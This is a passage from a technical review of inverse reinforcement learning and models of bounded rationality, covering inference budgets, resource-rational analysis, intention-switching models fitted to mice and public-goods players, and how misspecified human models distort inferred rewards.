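In the last experiment, 50 people saw a walker who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's detour. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people agreed. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues see the human majority as support for their approach, but the margin of error is 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still suggests that many people don't simply count choices.

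All three experiments test whether the model's inferences match people's, not whether they are correct. Alice is fictional, so she has no real preferences to check the inferences against, and people could share a mistaken theory of temptation. Evans and colleagues list a better standard than human judgement among the priorities for further work.

### Search cut short

Alice could have worked out the best route in her head, but many problems have too many possibilities for anyone to examine. Boltzmann rationality handles these problems badly because the probability of a choice depends on how good it is, not on how hard it is to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that navigates a maze and prefers an orange star to a blue one. When walls make the route to the orange star harder to work out without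 making it longer, the agent goes to the blue star instead. The Boltzmann formula predicts the same behaviour as before, because the value of each route is unchanged.

Their alternative is to estimate how much computation the agent does. If $b$ is the budget, such as the number of steps it searches ahead, and $\pi_b$ is the policy that results from stopping there, the probability of an action is

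$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_b p(b)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)$$

The observer fits the distribution $p(b)$ along with the reward, separately for each person or group. Running a new search for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use "anytime" algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A single run to the largest budget also produces the answer for every smaller one.

An agent that cuts its search short, unlike one with a short horizon, still takes into account what lies beyond the point where it stops, but it has to rely on a rough guess. A rat that searches only as far as the passage might guess the passage's value from the smell of food. It would turn right when the smell was strong, but wrongly turn left whenever the air was still.

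Jacob and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the mazes, simulated agents with budgets of 1 to 20 steps looked for the best of five exits. In a colour game, one person described one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out, and the budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player would understand a word. In chess games played by people, the budget was the number of positions the player examined. For the comparison model, they fitted the amount of noise or, in chess, how widely the search explores.

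| Task, and how players were grouped | Correct predictions, fitted budget | Correct predictions, comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, by agent | 44% | 20% |
| Colour game, by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour game, by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, by player's rating | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| Chess, by time allowed | 44.2% | 43.6% |

The budget model has a large advantage only in the mazes, where the simulated agents followed it by design. The two kinds of model predict real people's behaviour about equally well. In chess, even a model that imitates human moves without any search predicts 42.1 per cent of them correctly.

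The fitted budgets are better evidence for the model than its predictions of the next move, which they improve only a little. In chess, the fitted budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, although the model had no information about which group ought to think more. In the colour game, the least successful pairs seemed to use words literally, while better pairs sometimes reasoned about how their partner would understand them. These patterns are what one would expect if the budget measures how much people reason.

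### Errors as the best use of limited thought

A limited budget raises the question of how an agent ought to spend it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that many apparent errors are what a mind would produce if it made the best use of limited time and computing power. Out of the mental strategies $h$ that a brain can carry out, the resource-rational one is

$$h^{*}=\arg\max_h\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\text{result of }h)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{cost}(h)\bigr]$$

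where $u$ is the value of the resulting decision, and the cost covers the time and mental effort that the person could have spent on something else. People don't have to solve this equation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning have mostly solved it for them and left them with simple rules that work well enough.

One example is anchoring, the tendency of numerical estimates to stay close to an initial guess. Suppose a person's first guess is 40 too low, and each adjustment halves the remaining error but takes 3 points of effort. If she loses 1 point for every unit of error, the first four adjustments would save her 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. She should therefore stop after the third, with an estimate that is still 5 too low. This error is a systematic bias because it always lies on the side of the first guess, but reducing it further would take more effort than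 it is worth.

Probability matching is another case. If one option is rewarded 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, people tend to choose the first about 70 per cent of the time instead of always. They would do this if they imagined a single outcome and picked whichever option won. That strategy is rewarded in 58 per cent of trials, and imagining three outcomes and going with the majority raises this to 61 per cent. If acting takes as long as imagining one outcome, imagining three halves the number of trials a person can complete, so imagining one earns far more reward per minute. If acting takes 100 times as long as imagining one outcome, imagining three earns slightly more. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people moved from matching towards always choosing the better option as the stakes rose, which fits this account.

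They extend the idea to many other biases, including hyperbolic discounting and the projection bias that makes hungry shoppers buy too much. If they are right, "cognitive bias" should mean a departure from the best strategy after accounting for the effort of thinking, rather than from the best possible strategy. Chan and colleagues' definition would still count these agents as irrational, because the reward doesn't include that effort.

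However, costs are hard to observe, so one can call any strategy resource-rational by assuming that every better strategy cost too much. For example, another person who stops adjusting when her estimate is still 20 too low is also resource-rational if each adjustment costs her between 10 and 20 points. Ortega and colleagues made a similar point about policies and the objectives they maximise.

Several commentaries published with the article make this objection. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs observe that the limiting resource changes with the topic: time in decisions, storage in memory, the number of variables in reasoning. They warn that this invites "just-so" stories, and would use one limit throughout, the amount of information a mental channel can carry. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue that the claim is empty when taken to the extreme, because whatever a brain does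 is the best that this exact brain could do. They also consider its more specific versions false. People drive drunk, die while taking selfies and forget to pull the ripcord of a parachute, and it is hard to see how saving effort could justify these mistakes.

Lieder and Griffiths had already called the freedom to revise assumed limits a "double-edged sword". They reply to Bates and colleagues that different limits really exist, since running out of time isn't the same as running out of memory. They say modellers should measure the limits independently, or judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour that wasn't used to fit it. The anchoring example shows how such a prediction could work. If a person stops 5 short when she loses 1 point per unit of error, making each adjustment must be as bad for her as losing between 2.5 and 5 points. Anywhere in that range, doubling the penalty for errors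 should make her adjust exactly once more and stop 2.5 short. If she still stops 5 short, either the theory or the assumption about how she adjusts is wrong.

This reply describes good practice, but modellers often can't follow it yet. Lieder and Griffiths concede that they frequently have to estimate the limits by fitting them to behaviour, and that the uncertainty makes the models hard to refute. Cvetomir Dimov, another commentator, says progress is slow because every experiment engages several mental processes at once, which makes it hard to isolate the limits of any one of them.

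The theory makes testable predictions, and some have failed. In simple visual judgements, people gather more evidence than they should to maximise their reward per unit of time. In planning tasks, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time taken, but their steps matched those of the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. Lieder and Griffiths say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present the approach as a way of generating hypotheses. They are also sympathetic to a commentary suggesting that mood disorders may be systematic departures from resource rationality, meaning errors that remain even after allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes.

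## Telling noise, changed goals and bad planning apart

A single harsh remark is compatible with every model described so far. The person may have misspoken, been too tired to choose her words, wanted to hurt someone, or misjudged the remark's consequences for her. Each explanation predicts a different pattern over many choices, so an observer who sees enough choices can often rule some explanations out.

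### What each model predicts

In this table, an "error" is a choice that is worse than another available one according to the agent's ordinary reward function.

| Model | When the stakes rise | Do errors have a direction? | Do they cluster in time? | Do several steps in a row serve the same odd goal? | After the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | Errors become much rarer | No | No | Only by chance | There is no episode |
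| β falls for a while | Errors become rarer, but more slowly while β is low | No | Yes | Only by chance | Choices are as reliable as before |
| Temporary reward change | Errors stop once the ordinary stakes outweigh the emotion | Yes, towards the emotion's goal | Yes | Yes | The old choices return, at once if the agent plans and slowly if it relies on stored values |
| Mood that distorts learning | Errors stop once the stakes outweigh the distortion | Yes, towards options the agent learned about in a good mood | Yes | Yes, if the steps lead to an overvalued option | Distorted values last until experience corrects them |
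| Faulty planner | Depends on the fault | Yes | Only if the situation does | Often | There is no episode, and the error returns with the situation |

Noise rarely produces a run of steps towards the same odd goal. Suppose that each of four steps offers two options, one worth 2 less than the other. At β = 1, a person takes the worse option all four times in about one attempt in 5,000. Even if she chooses at random, she does so in only one attempt in 16. If an emotion reverses the values, so that the worse option is worth 2 more to her, she takes it all four times in 60 per cent of attempts.

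Faulty planners differ most in how they respond to higher stakes. The rat that looks one step ahead turns left however large the pellet is, while a person who is saving mental effort thinks for longer when more depends on the answer. A planning error is therefore easier to recognise by the situation that triggers it. Alice, for example, gives in whenever she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, whatever the day or her mood. One person's habit can look the same, but habits differ between people, whereas steep discounting draws everyone towards the earlier reward.

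Regret is weaker evidence than it seems that someone acted against her goals at the time. A person who apologises the next morning may have wanted, for an hour, to hurt the other person, or may have wanted to be kind all along and chosen her words carelessly. Her calm goals favour an apology either way. If she keeps avoiding the other person after calming down, she probably also learned something while angry.

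### An invented example: 100 messages

The numbers in this example are invented. A man answers 100 messages, 20 of them just after a provocation. He is harsh in 16 of those 20 answers and in 2 of the other 80, so 18 per cent of all his answers are harsh. Suppose that when he is calm, a polite answer is worth 2 more to him than a harsh one.

A model with a single β has to match the overall rate of harsh answers. Solving $1/(1+e^{2\beta})=0.18$ gives a β of 0.76. The model then predicts 3.6 harsh answers after provocations and 14.4 at other times, which matches the observed total but not the observed split between the two situations.

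If provocation can lower β, the calm answers determine its usual value. He is harsh in 2.5 per cent of them, which gives $\beta=\tfrac12\log 39\approx1.83$. Provocation can lower β only as far as 0, where he chooses at random and is harsh half the time, so this model predicts at most 10 harsh answers out of 20. Even at β = 0, he would give 16 or more harsh answers only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The data don't rule the model out, but it explains them poorly.

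A temporary reward change can explain them. Keep β at 1.83 and let a provocation add $m$ to the value of a harsh answer. To make him harsh 80 per cent of the time, $m$ has to satisfy

$$1.83\,(m-2)=\log\frac{16}{4}\approx1.39,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\approx2.76$$

| Model | Harsh answers after provocation | Harsh answers otherwise | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data | 16 of 20 | 2 of 80 | |
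| β = 0.76 throughout | 3.6 | 14.4 | −47.1 |
| β = 1.83, falling to 0 | 10 | 2 | −23.2 |
| β = 1.83, provocation adds 2.76 | 16 | 2 | −19.4 |

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole sequence of answers, so a higher value means a better fit. The last two models each have two adjustable parameters, and the data are about 47 times as probable under the reward-change model as under the other.

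A negative β of −0.69 after provocations would fit equally well, since it makes the man prefer whatever is worse. Raising the stakes can separate these explanations. If the provocation comes from his boss, for example, a harsh answer might lower his reward by 3 more than usual. With the reward change, he is then harsh only 1.6 per cent of the time. With a β of 0 he is still harsh half the time, and with the negative β he is harsh 97 per cent of the time.

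Bad planning is harder to rule out. After a provocation, a harsh answer might satisfy him at once, while the bad consequences come days later and he discounts them too steeply. One test would be to tell him that his answer will not be sent until next week. The satisfaction of seeing it arrive would then be delayed too, so he would have less reason to be harsh if the problem is steep discounting, but he may still write a harsh answer if he wants the other person to suffer.

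An observer who ignores the provocations also misjudges what he prefers when calm. If she knows that β is 1.83 but pools all 100 answers, she estimates that he values politeness $\log(82/18)/1.83\approx0.83$ more than harshness, when the true difference is 2. If more than about 61 per cent of the messages had followed a provocation, she would conclude that he prefers to be harsh.

### Finding changes of goal in behaviour

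Someone studying an animal usually has no record of what provoked it, and has to infer from its behaviour when its goals changed. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let goals change gradually. They use a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a value to every place, and give each map a weight that drifts over time:

$$r_t(s)=\sum_k w_k(t)\,u_k(s),\qquad w_k(t+1)=w_k(t)+\varepsilon_k(t)$$

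Here $u_k$ is a goal map, $w_k$ is its weight and $\varepsilon_k$ is a small random change drawn from a normal distribution. For example, as an animal drinks, the weight on a map that assigns value to the water supply could fall a little at every step.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, instead assume that goals switch abruptly. In their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, an animal has $K$ reward functions, which they call intentions. At each step it follows one of them, using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. A table $\Lambda$ gives the probability of moving from each intention to each other one. The method works as follows:

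1. Choose $K$, guess $K$ reward functions, and start with a $\Lambda$ in which the animal keeps its current intention about 95 per cent of the time.
2. Calculate the policy that follows from each reward function.
3. For every step, calculate the probability that the animal was following each intention, given the whole trajectory.
4. Use these probabilities to update $\Lambda$ and the probability of starting with each intention.
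5. For each intention, draw a sample of steps, including each step with the probability found in step 3, and infer a new reward function from that sample.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 uses evidence from both before and after the moment in question. Let $f_t(i)$ be the joint probability of all the actions up to time $t$ and of intention $i$ at that time, and let $b_t(i)$ be the probability of all later actions if the intention at time $t$ is $i$. Each can be calculated from its neighbour:

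$$f_t(i)=\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_j f_{t-1}(j)\,\Lambda_{ji},\qquad b_t(i)=\sum_j\Lambda_{ij}\,\pi_j(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,b_{t+1}(j)$$

The probability of intention $i$ at time $t$ is proportional to $f_t(i)\,b_t(i)$.

Suppose the observer has three of the man's answers, which are harsh, polite and harsh in that order, but doesn't know about the provocations. She assumes that he is harsh 2.5 per cent of the time when calm and 80 per cent when angry, that he is equally likely to begin in either state, and that he stays in the same state from one message to the next 90 per cent of the time. The polite answer alone would give a 17 per cent probability that he was angry when he wrote it, but the harsh answers on either side raise this to 91 per cent.

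Step 5 works because, at β = 1, the difference between two Q-values equals the difference between the logarithms of the two choice probabilities. The observer counts how often the animal took each action in each state, takes logarithms, and subtracts what each action is worth later on:

$$\mu(s,a)=\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

$$r(s,a)-\bar r(s)=\mu(s,a)-\bar\mu(s)$$

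The bars denote averages over the actions in that state. For the man's answers, which have no later consequences in this model, politeness scores 3.66 higher than harshness when he is calm and 1.39 lower when he is angry. These are the earlier gaps, 2 and −0.76, multiplied by 1.83.

Because the method fixes β at 1, it has no separate way to represent carelessness. An animal whose β falls for a while would seem to acquire another intention, whose rewards are a scaled-down version of its usual ones. An observer should therefore check whether the new reward function changes the order of the options or only brings their values closer together before calling it a new goal.

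### Switching that depends on the past

In Zhu and colleagues' model, the chance of switching depends only on the current intention. An animal that has just become thirsty is as likely to lose its thirst as one that has been drinking for several minutes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the switching depend on where the animal is, and the rewards on where it has recently been. They report that this works better than leaving out the history, in both simulated and real behaviour. But the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. In a maze with 127 locations, a history of two locations requires 16,129 states.

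Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, published in May 2026, use a recurrent neural network to avoid this. The network updates a summary of the trajectory at every step and turns it into a weight $f_k$ for each intention. The probability that the animal is following intention $k$ is then

$$P(z_t=k)=\frac{f_k\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_j\,\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

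The rest of the method is similar to Zhu and colleagues', but each reward function uses all the steps, weighted by these probabilities, instead of a random sample.

Sheng and colleagues tested the recurrent model on simulated agents with a "frustration counter". Each agent tries to cross a 5 × 5 grid, and its counter rises by 1 whenever it meets a barrier. The chance that it gives up and heads back is 15 per cent at the first barrier, 30 per cent at the second and 45 per cent at the third, so about two-thirds of agents have given up by then. The recurrent model predicted held-out behaviour best, with hierarchical inverse Q-learning close behind. It was also the most accurate at recovering the goal of turning back, with an error of 5.60, compared with 6.12 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning and 6.74 for a method that assumes one fixed reward. Sheng and colleagues say it was the most accurate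 for the original goal too, but in their detailed results the fixed-reward method has a lower error for that goal (2.06 against 2.40).

### Mice in a labyrinth

These methods share a test case from an earlier study, in which Rosenberg and others recorded two groups of ten mice moving freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. One group was short of water, which it could get at only one location, at most once every 90 seconds.

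Zhu and colleagues fitted their model to 200 trajectories from thirsty mice and 207 from mice that were not short of water, and held out a fifth of each set to test its predictions. Two intentions gave the best balance between fit and number of parameters in both groups. In the thirsty group, one intention, which Zhu and colleagues call "thirsty", leads straight to the water, and the other, which they call "tired", leads back to the entrance. The "thirsty" intention is more likely early in a trajectory and the "tired" one later. The other group had a similar "tired" intention and an "exploring" one, which kept the mice wandering in the maze.

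The model predicted held-out movements better than the smoothly varying weights did. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that goals change in steps, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In a simulated grid world, their method also did better when both methods had to assume a single fixed reward, so some of its advantage probably comes from how it calculates rewards rather than from switching. They also ran it from ten random starting points and kept the run that best fitted the held-out data, which overstates how well it would fit new data. Even though the simulated agent switched goals abruptly, smooth weights with a suitable setting recovered one of its two goals more accurately than their method did.

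Sheng and colleagues divided the thirsty group's movements into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. Their model found three intentions, "water", "home" and "explore", which agree with those Ke and colleagues found. Its average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' method. These figures correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 52 and 48 per cent for the moves the mice actually made. Guessing at random among the four possible moves would give 25 per cent.

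Adding more intentions kept improving the fit:

| Number of intentions | Held-out log-likelihood | Average probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.760 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.646 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.587 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.546 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.521 | 59% |

Each intention adds 508 reward values, one for each action in each location. Testing on held-out data normally prevents this extra flexibility from inflating a model's score, but it may not have done so here. In the maze experiments, the network's input at each step includes the move that the model is supposed to predict. If the score uses the resulting weights, as the model's equations imply, the network can use the move to select the intention that explains it.

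The man's messages show how much this could matter. If the network is given a harsh answer, it can select the angry intention, under which harsh answers have a probability of 80 per cent. If it is given a polite one, it can select the calm intention, under which polite answers have a probability of 97.5 per cent. The score is high in both cases even though the network predicted nothing, and the two probabilities add up to far more than 100 per cent. With more intentions available, the score should rise further.

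The choice of three intentions therefore depends on judgement. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the improvement slows after that, because the task has two obvious goals plus exploration, and because Ke and colleagues had also used three. These are sensible reasons to describe the behaviour with three intentions, but they don't show that a mouse has three goals.

### When a new intention is partly noise

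Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice that chose between two water spouts. Only one spout gave water at a time, and it changed once a mouse was doing well. The best strategy is to stay with a spout that has just given water and to switch after a failure. Two or three intentions fitted about equally well, and they chose three because these were easier to interpret:

| Intention | What the mice do | Correct choices |
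|---|---|---|
| "Exploitation" | Stay after a success, switch after a failure | 86% |
| "Disengaged" | Usually stay after a success, choose at random after a failure | 64% |
| "Exploration" | Switch whatever happened last time | 56% |

The "exploration" intention looks like a real change of policy, because it reverses what the mice do after a success, which is hard to explain with a change in β. It also tended to appear for a few trials just after the water had moved. The "disengaged" intention looks more like noise, since after a success the mice prefer the same choice as before, and after a failure they have no preference. A β that falls after failures would produce much the same behaviour, although the method describes both intentions as new reward functions.

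### People in public-goods games

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied hierarchical inverse Q-learning to people who repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a shared project. In each round, player $i$ receives an amount $e$, contributes $c_i$ of it and earns

$$e-c_i+\mu\sum_j c_j$$

With four players and $\mu=0.5$, for example, each token contributed returns half a token to every player. The group gains one token in total, but the contributor loses half a token.

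The researchers combined 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people from earlier experiments. They first grouped people whose contributions followed a similar course, even if the changes came in different rounds. They then fitted a model with two intentions, which they interpret as cooperating and defecting (keeping the money). In the ten-round games, one group contributed little throughout, and two groups kept contributing a lot. A fourth group started near the maximum, then abruptly stopped contributing and never resumed. The fifth group's contributions declined more gradually.

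The remaining group, the "Switchers", made up 21.4 per cent of participants and went back and forth. Earlier studies had often labelled such players "confused" or "other", but Hausladen and colleagues argue that they decide in a distinct way, by continually trying out both intentions.

A single noisy policy explains the Switchers' data about as well. The Switchers changed intention with a probability of 39 to 48 per cent per round, so knowing their intention in one round was almost no help in predicting the next. At exactly 50 per cent, each round's intention would be independent of the last, and the two-intention model would be identical to a single policy that mixes both kinds of behaviour at random. The errors have no direction and do not cluster, which matches the pattern for a fixed β in the table at the start of this section. The Switchers also responded only weakly to what the others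 contributed (a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.41 for other players), which is as compatible with inattention as with experimentation. A better test would fit a single noisy policy to the Switchers alone and check whether adding a second intention improves predictions of held-out rounds.

Hausladen and colleagues found more Switchers in shorter games. They made up 41 per cent of players in 7-round games, 34 per cent in 10-round games, 10 per cent in 20-round games and none in 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that players start out undecided and settle on a strategy if they have time. But the 7-round games had groups of 10, 40 or 100 people, while the longer ones mostly had three to five, so group size could explain part of the difference. They advise being patient with a partner who briefly stops cooperating, which is reasonable whether the partner is undecided or has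 lapsed at random, since a random lapse is also likely to reverse itself.

The players who stopped contributing for good are better evidence of a lasting change, but their reward may not be what changed. A player whose goals stay the same may cooperate until another player lets her down, then refuse to contribute again as punishment.

### Why an intention is not yet an emotion

These methods recover a reward function that explains some stretches of behaviour better than others, and the researchers name it afterwards. "Tired" and "home" are two names for much the same behaviour in the same maze. A mouse might return to the entrance because it is tired, because it feels safer there, or because it has drunk enough.

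An agent's intention can also change while its overall goal stays the same. Sheng and colleagues applied their model to recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm. It divided the movements into approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments, which are stages of a single task rather than emotions. Similarly, a thirsty mouse whose constant goal is to keep its body in balance would look for water first and go home later.

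To connect an intention with an emotion, researchers need evidence from outside the behaviour they fitted, such as a known provocation, a physiological measurement or people's reports of how they feel. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a check of this kind, although its model does not switch between rewards. It infers rewards from 159 sequences of spontaneous mouse behaviour, such as sniffing and grooming, and compares them with dopamine measurements. The correlation was about 0.3, which is encouraging for a method that used only behaviour. However, this accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation, and dopamine is not a direct measure of any particular emotion.

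### The cost of letting the reward change

Allowing the reward to change over time makes it harder to identify. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that chooses by the Boltzmann formula with soft values and whose reward may be different at every step. If its policy at time $t$ is $\pi_t$, an observer can pick any function $\nu_t(s)$ she likes, as long as it is 0 at the end, and calculate

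$$r_t(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a\mid s)+\nu_t(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nu_{t+1}(s')\bigr]$$

These rewards reproduce the policy exactly, and each of the infinitely many choices for $\nu$ gives another explanation. The simplest choice sets $\nu$ to 0 everywhere, so the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. Under this explanation, the agent always wants to do whatever it does, so the observer has learned nothing about its goals.

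Shehab and colleagues narrow the choice by looking for the explanation with the fewest changes in reward. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the trajectory, extending a period for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy. It then places a switch and begins a new period. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of switches and that the calculation remains manageable as the problem grows.

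They tested it in a 5 × 5 grid over 50 steps, with five real switches, and repeated the test for ten sets of rewards:

| Simulated trajectories | Switches found, on average |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

The mouse studies had 200 to 240 trajectories per group. The comparison isn't direct, because Shehab and colleagues estimate a separate policy for every time step, while the mouse models reuse a few reward functions throughout. But it does show how much the mouse models depend on their assumptions about when and how goals change. The true number of switches may also be higher than the minimum. An agent whose goals changed ten times will seem to have changed them five times if five changes can explain what it did.

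The methods also differ in the foresight they assume. Zhu and colleagues assume that mice plan as if their present intention will last forever, while Shehab and colleagues assume that the agent knows every future change in its reward. Suppose a mouse is five steps from the water and will stop being thirsty after three. If it doesn't foresee this, it sets off anyway, and an observer who assumes foresight will wrongly conclude that it will still be thirsty when it arrives.

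## What an observer infers with the right and the wrong model

An observer who misjudges how far ahead a mouse plans will also misjudge how thirsty it is. To measure the effect of such mistakes, researchers need agents whose true rewards they know. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated people, gave each one a single irrationality from their catalogue of altered Bellman updates, and compared observers who knew about the irrationality with observers who didn't.

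### Inference with the right model

The main test used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of two next states with random probabilities. Three of the states carried a reward, each with four possible values, so there were $4^3=64$ candidate reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated her beliefs using Bayes' rule exactly, so there was no approximation error.

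Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, $-\log P(\theta^{*}\mid\xi)$, where $\theta^{*}$ is the true reward function and $\xi$ is the behaviour she saw. Lower is better. If she starts with all 64 candidates equally likely and learns nothing, her log loss is $\log 64\approx4.16$. It falls to 0.69 if she ends up giving the true reward function a probability of one half, and rises to 6.9 if she gives it one in a thousand, so a confident mistake can score worse than learning nothing.

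Chan and colleagues found that, for every irrationality except loss aversion, at least one setting led to better inference of the agent's rewards than perfect rationality, given enough data and an observer who knew the setting. They had expected perfectly rational agents to reveal the most about their rewards. With 30 steps, an optimist with $\omega=3.16$ was the most informative, followed by an agent with a distorted sense of control ($n=0.1$) and a Boltzmann-rational agent with a β of 10. At $n=0.1$, the agent underestimates its control, which is the opposite of the usual illusion of control.

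Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. Chan and colleagues compared the best setting of each type with perfect rationality, so their result shows that some biases are informative but leaves open whether an ordinary person's are.

### Why a biased agent can reveal more

A perfect planner often does the same thing under different rewards. Suppose the rat has a crumb worth 2 on its left, and the observer wants to know whether the pellet on the right is worth 10 or 30.

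| Rat | Value of turning right if the pellet is worth 10 | If it is worth 30 | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, $\gamma=0.9$ | 9 | 27 | Right in both cases |
| Short-sighted, $\gamma=0.1$ | 1 | 3 | Left, then right |

The short-sighted rat's choice tells the observer what the pellet is worth, while the far-sighted rat's choice tells her nothing. Chan and colleagues measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward:

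$$I(\theta;\pi)=H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid\pi)$$

$H$ is entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability. With two equally likely pellets, $H(\theta)=\log 2\approx0.69$. Learning the short-sighted rat's policy removes all uncertainty about $\theta$, so the mutual information between $\theta$ and the policy is 0.69, compared with 0 for the far-sighted rat. No method of inference can reduce the average log loss by more than the mutual information.

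If the pellet is worth either 1 or 10, the result reverses. The far-sighted rat turns left in the first case and right in the second, while the short-sighted rat turns left in both. The far-sighted rat starts to turn right at a threshold of 2.2, and the short-sighted rat at 20. A bias helps the observer if it moves the threshold into the range where she is uncertain, and can hurt if it moves the threshold out of that range. The simulation results therefore depend on which candidate rewards the researchers chose.

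The same thing happened in Chan and colleagues' second test, which used the simulated sheet of ice and 25 candidate reward functions. In one case, a perfect planner walked around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a second reward was worth 1 or nothing. A planner that looked five steps ahead went for the second reward if it was worth 1, so an observer could tell from its route which value the second reward had.

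The third test was the driving simulation, where only the short-sighted drivers ever went off the road to overtake. The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned, but not which of four candidate weights the driver placed on speed, so her log loss was $\log 4\approx1.39$ before she saw anything.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained | Log loss | Similarity of inferred to true reward | Result of driving by the inferred reward |
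|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The observer gains about as much information as one would expect from a single yes-or-no signal. If a driver overtakes under two of the four weights, seeing whether she overtakes provides $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, compared with 0.56 nats if she overtakes under only one.

The last two columns come from a different inference method, which returns a single best estimate. A similarity of 1 means that the inferred weights are in the right proportions, and a result of 1 means that driving by them is as good as driving by the true weights. Chan and colleagues started this method's search at the true weights, which makes its successes less impressive. They also show that a poor estimate of the reward can still lead to fairly good driving in the situation where the observer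 learned it. The estimate's errors may matter more in new situations, which is where inferring a reward is most useful, since in the same situation a robot could copy the person.

Chan and colleagues also prove that the advantage of irrationality can be arbitrarily large. In one proof, the planner encodes its reward in its policy. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 deterministic policies, enough to give each of 64 rewards its own. No real person plans like this, but another proof uses Boltzmann rationality. One action is worth some positive whole number $\theta$ and the other is worth 0. A perfect planner always takes the first action, whatever $\theta$ is, but a Boltzmann-rational agent takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\theta})$, which is different for every $\theta$.

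This proof assumes that the observer knows the exact probabilities. At β = 1, the agent takes the worse action 0.67 per cent of the time if $\theta$ is 5 and 0.25 per cent if it is 6, so the observer would typically need well over a thousand choices to tell the two values apart with 95 per cent confidence. She also has to know β, because otherwise she can't separate it from the size of $\theta$.

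### Mistaking a bias for noise

In practice, observers usually assume Boltzmann rationality, whatever the person's biases. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed it with a β of 10, her inferences became much worse. The harm was far greater than the differences in inference quality between types of irrationality, and in some cases she would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep her prior beliefs.

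The short-sighted rat shows how this can happen. Suppose the pellet is equally likely to be worth 1 or 10, and the rat turns left in either case. An observer who assumes a far-sighted rat with a β of 1 sees one left turn and puts the probability that the pellet is worth 10 at only 0.1 per cent. Her log loss is almost 0 if the pellet is worth 1 and 6.7 if it is worth 10, for an average of 3.4, compared with 0.69 if she had ignored the rat. After a second left turn, her average loss rises to 6.7.

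An approximately correct model can prevent most of this damage. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the type of irrationality but not its strength did better than one who assumed noise. Even an observer who confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short horizon, did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. In the rat's case, an observer who wrongly thinks it looks only one step ahead expects a left turn whatever the pellet is worth, so seeing one neither informs nor misleads her about the pellet's value.

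Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but they haven't tested this with real people. For the bias to help, people would have to apply it consistently.

### How small errors in the model affect the reward

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so an observer needs to know whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure model error as the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the policy the observer assumes, and reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

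The discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of recorded actions, a person can differ from the observer's model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead her to infer a badly wrong reward. The error can be at least half the distance between the two most different candidate rewards.

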